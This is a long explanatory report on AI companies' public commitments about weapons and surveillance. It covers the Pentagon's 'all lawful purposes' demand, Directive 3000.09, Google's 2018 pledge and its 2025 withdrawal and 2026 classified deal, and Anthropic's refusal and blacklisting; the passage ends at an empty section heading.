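# Why AI developers publish their value commitments, and how commercial and military pressure shapes them

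## What a public value commitment is, and what the military asks of AI companies

A public value commitment is a company's public statement of what it will or will not do on ethical grounds. AI developers have made such commitments on many subjects, and some of the most contested concern weapons and surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refuses to let the US military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By contrast, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argues that American engineers ought to build AI weapons. His position is as much a value commitment as Anthropic's, since both rest on a claim about what a company should do.

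The customer in most of these disputes is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with leading AI companies, eight of them according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on military AI.

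Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude, or any other leading model, in an autonomous weapon. So the companies and the Pentagon have mostly argued about what the Pentagon may do with a model later and who decides.

### Five forms of commitment

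Commitments come in five main forms, which differ in who can undo them and how much work that takes. A speech or manifesto is the easiest to undo. Karp has made his case for AI weapons in speeches and in a book, but he could abandon it in his next interview, and the only consequence would be embarrassment.

Published principles are a list that a company issues in its own name rather than one executive's. Google's 2018 list ruled out AI for weapons, and its management withdrew that pledge in 2025. A company's management can change its principles at any time by editing a web page, although employees and reporters can then compare the old and new versions.

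A usage policy is a company's rules for how customers may use its models. Anthropic's policy prohibits customers from using Claude to incite violence or to develop or design weapons. A usage policy binds customers much more than the company, which can normally rewrite it on its own or grant exceptions. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy for the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

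A technical restriction is a limit the company builds into the model or into the way it delivers the model. The company may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI's post about its early 2026 contract, says that OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, runs its own classifiers on them, and does not install them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. The company's engineers can lift restrictions like these, but they may have to retrain or redeploy the model to do it. The Pentagon cannot easily lift them while OpenAI runs the safety software.

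A contract clause is the hardest form of commitment to undo on paper, because neither party can change it without the other's agreement. OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from letting the AI independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". But the Pentagon can still end the contract "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the supplier. And where a clause's limit depends on Department policy, as OpenAI's does, officials can change the limit by changing the policy.

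The ranking is therefore rough. Both parties must agree to change a contract clause, but the clause depends on the customer to honour it, whereas a classifier works whether or not the customer cooperates. Companies also use several forms at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's refusals in a public statement and added that its contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two uses. He was defending red lines, which are uses that a company says it will not permit whatever the customer offers or threatens. A company can draw a red line in any of the five forms.

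### Fully autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack, but people who argue about such weapons often use the term differently. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of a shared meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Governments have not agreed on an international definition either.

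The Department of Defense has its own definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked. Military writers often make the same distinctions by saying that the human is "in the loop" when an operator picks the target, "on the loop" when an operator can only halt the attack, and "out of the loop" when nobody intervenes after launch.

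Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a missile at a formation that a scout has just reported has picked the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and chooses the moment to strike. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to find and destroy any tank of a certain type in a valley.

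For both kinds, the directive's central rule is that designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive also requires the military to test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers to review it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input.

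Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from a second panel of three before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The main exemptions from this review are for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

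The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that US policy prohibits them. When the revised directive came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

As the Congressional Research Service explains the rule, "human judgment" requires people to make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to approve each attack. A commander who studies the area, judges the risk acceptable and launches the weapon can satisfy the rule even if the weapon then chooses its own targets.

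How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the case. A 2018 US government paper defended the word as flexible, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. The argument has some merit, since a ship's defences may have only seconds to react to a salvo of missiles, while a patrol drone over a town does not face the same constraint. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against these weapons, argued that the 2023 revision had failed to clear up an ambiguity from 2012. Other governments have looked for a firmer standard. Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal. That phrase also needs interpreting, but "control" is a stronger word than "judgment".

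Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, not a statute, so the executive branch can change it. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal warned that officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without congressional approval. In this case they could not do all of that quietly, because Congress has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report waivers. But the notice requirement gives Congress no veto, and officials may not have to report a looser reading of the word "appropriate".

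The current administration is using this freedom. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave Secretary of War Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. That autumn Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later the project's leaders set deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

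*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog on the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons. Officials acknowledged that these projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. If an AI company relies on Pentagon policy to prevent a use it objects to, officials can still rewrite that policy, and they do not always follow it.

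### What "all lawful purposes" means

The Pentagon asks AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", with no further limits set by the company. Hegseth made this a general rule in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. According to Defense One (2026), the new wording means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the military applies to force in general.

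The case for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and their commanders are accountable for the use of force, while suppliers are not. A company that can refuse a use might do so in the middle of an operation. Officials worried about this after Anthropic reportedly asked how they had used Claude. Common Dreams quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic conceded much of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it held that a supplier may still decline to sell a product for a use that the product cannot perform safely or that would undermine democratic values.

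Parnell also called it a "fake" narrative that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons with no human involvement. Even if neither side wanted these uses, they had reason to disagree over the contract, because "all lawful purposes" preserves the Pentagon's right to pursue them later, while the company's red line would remove that right.

The two terms also differ in scope. Suppose the military wants to send a swarm of drones into an area where jamming cuts all communication, with orders to destroy any air-defence radar they find. A commander has studied the area and chosen when to launch. The orders name a class of target rather than a specific group of targets, so the drones are autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. If the senior officials approve them and the lawyers find no breach of the law of war, the mission is lawful. The Pentagon could truthfully say that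 a human was involved. A company with a red line against fully autonomous weapons would still have to refuse, because no human would decide on each attack.

In his June memorandum, Trump forbade national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but they may still use it for any surveillance the law permits, however broad.

OpenAI tried to accept the Pentagon's term and keep its own limits. One of its stated red lines bars any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the matching contract clause applies only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause rules out very little. OpenAI maintains that the contract also locks in the current law on autonomous weapons.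 Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that it appears not to. If they are right, OpenAI's red line on weapons depends mainly on its technical restrictions.

The government has since acted against technical restrictions as well. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

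A harsher penalty is the supply chain risk designation. It is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from covered contracts. Hegseth ordered one against Anthropic in February 2026. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

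### Comparing the cases

Five questions make it possible to compare one company's commitment with another's:

1. What did the company say, and in which of the five forms?
2. What prompted it to speak: a contract, a staff protest, a rival's move, a demand from the government?
3. What did it stand to lose? A promise to give up business that nobody has offered is cheap, and so tells an outsider little about whether the company means it.
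4. What pressure followed, and from whom?
5. Did the commitment survive, in practice as well as in wording?

The answers bear on several rival explanations of why companies state their values. One is market competition, in which companies announce values to win customers, recruits and investors from their rivals, and revise them when a rival gains by having fewer scruples. Another is scaling costs, the growing bill for the computing power, data and staff behind leading models, which pushes companies towards any customer who can pay. A third is pressure from the state, which can reward a company for accepting its terms and punish it for refusing. Pressure from staff may also be the cause, since skilled engineers are scarce and can protest or leave. Or the leaders may believe what they say and be willing to lose money over it.

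## Google: a weapons pledge made in 2018 and withdrawn in 2025

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees objected to a Pentagon contract. It withdrew the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Employees protested again, but this time Google kept the agreement.

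### The DeepMind sale and Project Maven

Google made an earlier, narrower commitment in 2014 when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that now builds Gemini under the name Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder who ran the lab until August 2026, has said that the sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, quotes Hassabis's description in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The condition Hassabis describes covered only technology that came out of DeepMind, so the rest of Google could still work for the Pentagon.

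By early 2018 Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Gizmodo broke the story in March (Fortune, 2018). Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Google's part in Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by the time the New York Times reported on the letter in April. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a figure of over 4,000.

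The signers believed that Google should not be "in the business of war", but they also warned that Maven would hurt the company commercially by damaging its brand and making it harder to recruit. Some colleagues had pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. The signers replied in the letter, quoted by Common Dreams (2018), that this made the work no less risky for Google, given its "Don't Be Evil" motto and its reach into the lives of billions of users.

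About a dozen employees resigned in May. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract, and a few days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles. The order of events suggests that the protest led to both decisions, though Google might have published some kind of principles anyway. The Associated Press reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (CBS News) that the company had been putting together a patchwork of policies on such questions for years. The protest probably determined the timing of the principles and their emphasis on weapons.

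### What Google ruled out in 2018

In the principles, Google set itself seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. It then listed four "AI applications we will not pursue". It would not design or deploy:

1. technologies likely to cause "overall harm", although where there was a material risk of harm Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
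2. weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
3. technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
4. technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was less than the employees had asked for. They wanted Google out of warfare technology altogether, but Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

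The scope of the weapons item depends on the words "principal purpose or implementation". They cover a missile guidance system but do not obviously cover a general-purpose product such as cloud storage. The principal purpose of cloud storage is not to injure anyone, though a particular installation might be covered. Google added that, in judging possible uses, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order.

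Even Maven is hard to classify under the pledge. Software that picks out objects in drone video does not itself injure anyone, but if officers use the results to choose targets, it arguably facilitates injury directly. The surveillance item was vaguer still, because Google did not specify which international norms it meant. Kelleher (2018) reported the announcement under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and "vague" was a fair description.

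Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, but it named nobody outside the company to enforce them. It also said in the same post that it was willing to adapt its approach.

Still, the pledge had some effect at first. Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) attributes that decision to the principles.

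In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter urging Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME, which reviewed a copy, traced the dispute to a conflict between DeepMind's pledge to stay out of military technology and Google's cloud business, which was selling services to governments and militaries, including AI developed inside DeepMind. The same year, Google fired dozens of employees who had protested against an Israeli military contract. Nusca (2025), in *Google's AI views evolve in an 'increasingly complex geopolitical landscape'*, quotes the memo in which Pichai told staff, "This is a business".

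### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

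The post did not mention that Google had dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

Google kept some of the 2018 wording. It still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 that test had applied to the first item on the list, while the weapons item held regardless of the benefits. After the revision, Google could apply the test to weapons projects too.

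Hassabis defended the change a few days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said, and repeated that benefits had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced commitments with imprecise language, and noted that the change came shortly after President Trump overturned his predecessor's order on AI safety. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration only weeks before. The timing suggests that Google may have acted to please the new administration, but does not show it.

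A better objection is that the reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave justify dropping the surveillance item much less clearly than dropping the weapons ban. If democracies need strong armed forces, and those forces need AI, then a company that believes in democracy has some reason to drop a ban on weapons work. But the surveillance item ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms, and a government that respects human rights should be able to accept that limit. Hassabis and Manyika did not explain why Google needed to remove it.

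### The classified agreement of April 2026

The Pentagon was using Gemini widely before it had a classified agreement with Google. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that runs on Gemini. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used contract records to describe similarly close ties between the military and several AI companies, including Google.

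Google's leaders defended this work to their staff. At a meeting in January 2026, Hassabis reportedly said that he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach and that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, said at the same meeting that the test was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. These quotations come from Claw Times, which was summarising another outlet's report of a recording.

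In late February the Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the term "all lawful purposes", and Turner began trying to keep Google from accepting the same term. He thought, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, that Google would ignore a petition, or even the loss of a hundred engineers, but not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. He chose to focus on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a personal pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act.

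Dean did take one public step when he signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in March to support Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had encouraged him to sign and had also gathered 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. Some Pentagon officials then grew warier of Google, according to a New York Times article that Turner quotes. They remembered that Google had dropped Maven, and some in the administration worried that it might back out again.

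Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. The terms would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Management could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose this to all AI staff in a yearly report. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud business two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days.

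Dean did not pursue the idea of heading the body. Turner then sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to more junior colleagues and, by his account, never gave a verdict.

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, on the grounds that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". In total, more than 600 employees signed it before the deal. News that Google had signed the agreement broke at almost the same time. Turner learned of the agreement from a chat group at 11:45 that night, and Google never announced it to staff.

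Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the terms let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The terms include a statement that Google does not intend its technology for mass surveillance within the US, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it in those ways. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to Turner, Google also accepted that it cannot veto a use and promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

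That last term undermines any technical restrictions Google builds in. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He thought OpenAI's contract was stricter because it appeared to contain some real guarantee on domestic surveillance and no duty to adjust filters. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

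Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software would send requests to the model without holding a copy of it. Turner doubts that this protects anyone. He makes an informed guess that the models run on servers inside the Pentagon's own closed network, where Google could not see the requests. Even if he is wrong about the servers, Google could hardly read classified traffic.

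The agreement alone probably would not have broken the 2018 principles, because Gemini is a general-purpose product and injuring people is not its principal purpose. A DeepMind researcher who objected to the deal conceded to Nolan that today's language models are too slow and too large to run aboard something like a drone. But the 2018 principles also ruled out deploying a technology whose "implementation" was to injure people, and Google has given up the power to stop the Pentagon from implementing Gemini that way. To keep its old promise, Google would have needed the kind of binding limit that Anthropic insisted on.

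Google replied to its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company says it applies oversight to its public-sector work. Turner himself gives some evidence of this, reporting that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But such a review works best on a project with an obvious military purpose. It can do little about a general licence, because Google does not know in advance how the Pentagon will use the model.

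According to Turner, Hassabis has also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". This goes further than his remark to Axios about values and intent, and it is hard to reconcile with a post in which he announced that Google was "updating our own AI Principles". He may have meant that Google weighed benefits against risks before and still does. Turner replies that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later.

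### Resignations and the union drive

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned the same month. The headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from Mayrhofer's explanation. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August several employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the agreement.

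The larger departures that same month are harder to interpret. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman. Dean left to found a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects Dean's exit to the Pentagon. Insiders did tell Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's troubles included a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", delayed models and the loss of senior people.

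In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and had stopped working the day after the April agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon. Her resignation letter also called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea". The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were leaving, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

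Other employees have stayed and tried to organise. In May, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the union had announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid. That figure excludes staff who had not joined the union. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees.

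After talks on voluntary recognition failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that rules on such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson, Tom Hewett, answered that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to staff on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays both statements from a report in WIRED.

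Earlier that month Google had agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices. As Stan (2026) explains in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Google did so because a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, not because its attitude to unions had changed.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that as of 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London staff. They hope that more than half will take part. Concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology prompted much of the drive, so it is not only a reaction to the Pentagon agreement. For the reasons given above, it is unclear whether restoring the 2018 wording would cancel that agreement. The right to refuse work might have more practical effect if enough engineers used it.

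### Why staff protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

More than 4,000 employees signed the Maven letter in 2018, while one researcher estimates that about 1,000 had signed the 2026 letter by early May. Staff in 2018 also had months to object to a contract that was coming up for renewal, and Google could let it lapse. The 2026 letter appeared just as Google was signing the agreement, and many employees still did not know about the agreement a week later, according to the same researcher.

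Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the protest was smaller because layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees' bargaining power. She also said Google learned from Maven to make organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She is describing much of this from outside, but current staff made similar points about their bargaining power. The firings of 2024 also gave employees a reason to hesitate before protesting.

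Money may also explain why Google withdrew the pledge. The Next Web argues that Google could afford to give up Maven because it was worth only a few million dollars, whereas the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions. This is an outsider's inference, and it fits 2018 imperfectly, because Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion contract that year, though it might not have won.

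Google may also have feared the government. By April 2026 the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Turner had warned managers that Google was exposed because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. Google has not said that any of this influenced it. The punishment of Anthropic came a year after Google gave up its pledge, so at most it helps to explain why Google accepted such weak terms.

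Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave. He infers that Dean made no such threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. But the Pentagon had ordered "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal. The contract might therefore look the same if Dean had threatened to leave and Pichai had signed anyway. Turner declines to describe what the two men discussed over lunch in March, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dean made the threat.

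The simplest explanation is that Google's leaders wanted the work in 2026 much more than they had wanted Maven. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that staff leverage has always come from making a project more trouble than it is worth. In 2018 that took a petition and a dozen resignations. Before the February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, Google had already withdrawn its pledge, supplied the model behind the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform and defended military work to its own staff, so protesters had to convince it that a far more valuable relationship was not worth keeping.

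The one visible effect of the 2018 protest was that Pentagon officials hesitated to use Google as a supplier. The protest may also have worsened the contract terms, since officials who feared another Maven would have had good reason to want a contract without a veto. This is speculation, but if it is right, the protest's success made it harder for the 2026 protest to succeed.

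## Anthropic: refusing the Pentagon on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a term that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. Google accepted the same term for Gemini two months later. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. By early October, the Pentagon had removed Claude from its systems, and Anthropic had kept both restrictions.

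### Claude's place in the military before the dispute

Anthropic had sought military work for some time, and by November 2024 it had partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir offered Claude on a platform cleared for data up to the "secret" level. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to run inside classified systems.

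Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's later lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts of the company's relationship with the Pentagon in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance. The July 2025 contract for up to $200 million was to run for two years. A month after signing it, Anthropic arranged with the government's purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

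Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for the military than for its commercial customers. The policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the officials who signed the July 2025 agreement therefore accepted both limits.

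Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which were promises in a contract that it had to trust the Pentagon to keep. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

### From the demand to the designation

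In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. From December until early March, Dario Amodei argued over the terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

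Relations worsened in January. After US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order on 9 January. He also said the department would not employ models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

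The emails became public in the summer through one of the lawsuits. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) recounts that Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles". He also refused to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

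On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

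The Pentagon then made what it called its "best and final" offer, which Anthropic could not accept, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon's draft wording seemed to Amodei to "completely remove our redlines". The Internet Governance Project, a technology policy research group, quoted the company's complaint about "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei announced his refusal on 26 February, and Michael responded by calling him a "liar" with a "God complex".

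At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal during the announcement (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The deal would have required Anthropic to allow data on Americans to be collected or analyzed, including their locations, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. If the source is right, the two sides still disagreed about an actual use of Claude, and not only about wording.

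OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. Anthropic promised to fight the designation in court and wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, and his letter reached Anthropic the next day. The letter had a narrower effect than his post, excluding Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. In a memorandum for the designation, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the memorandum's date, he sent Amodei a new draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here".

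They did not reach an agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that on 5 March the Pentagon announced the designation was "effective immediately". The same day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military replaced it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump told Politico he had "fired" Anthropic "like dogs".

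The lost $200 million contract was small for a company that had raised $30 billion in February. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much greater threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers and suppliers also work for the military. Amodei had known about that threat for at least two days when he refused.

### The statement of 26 February

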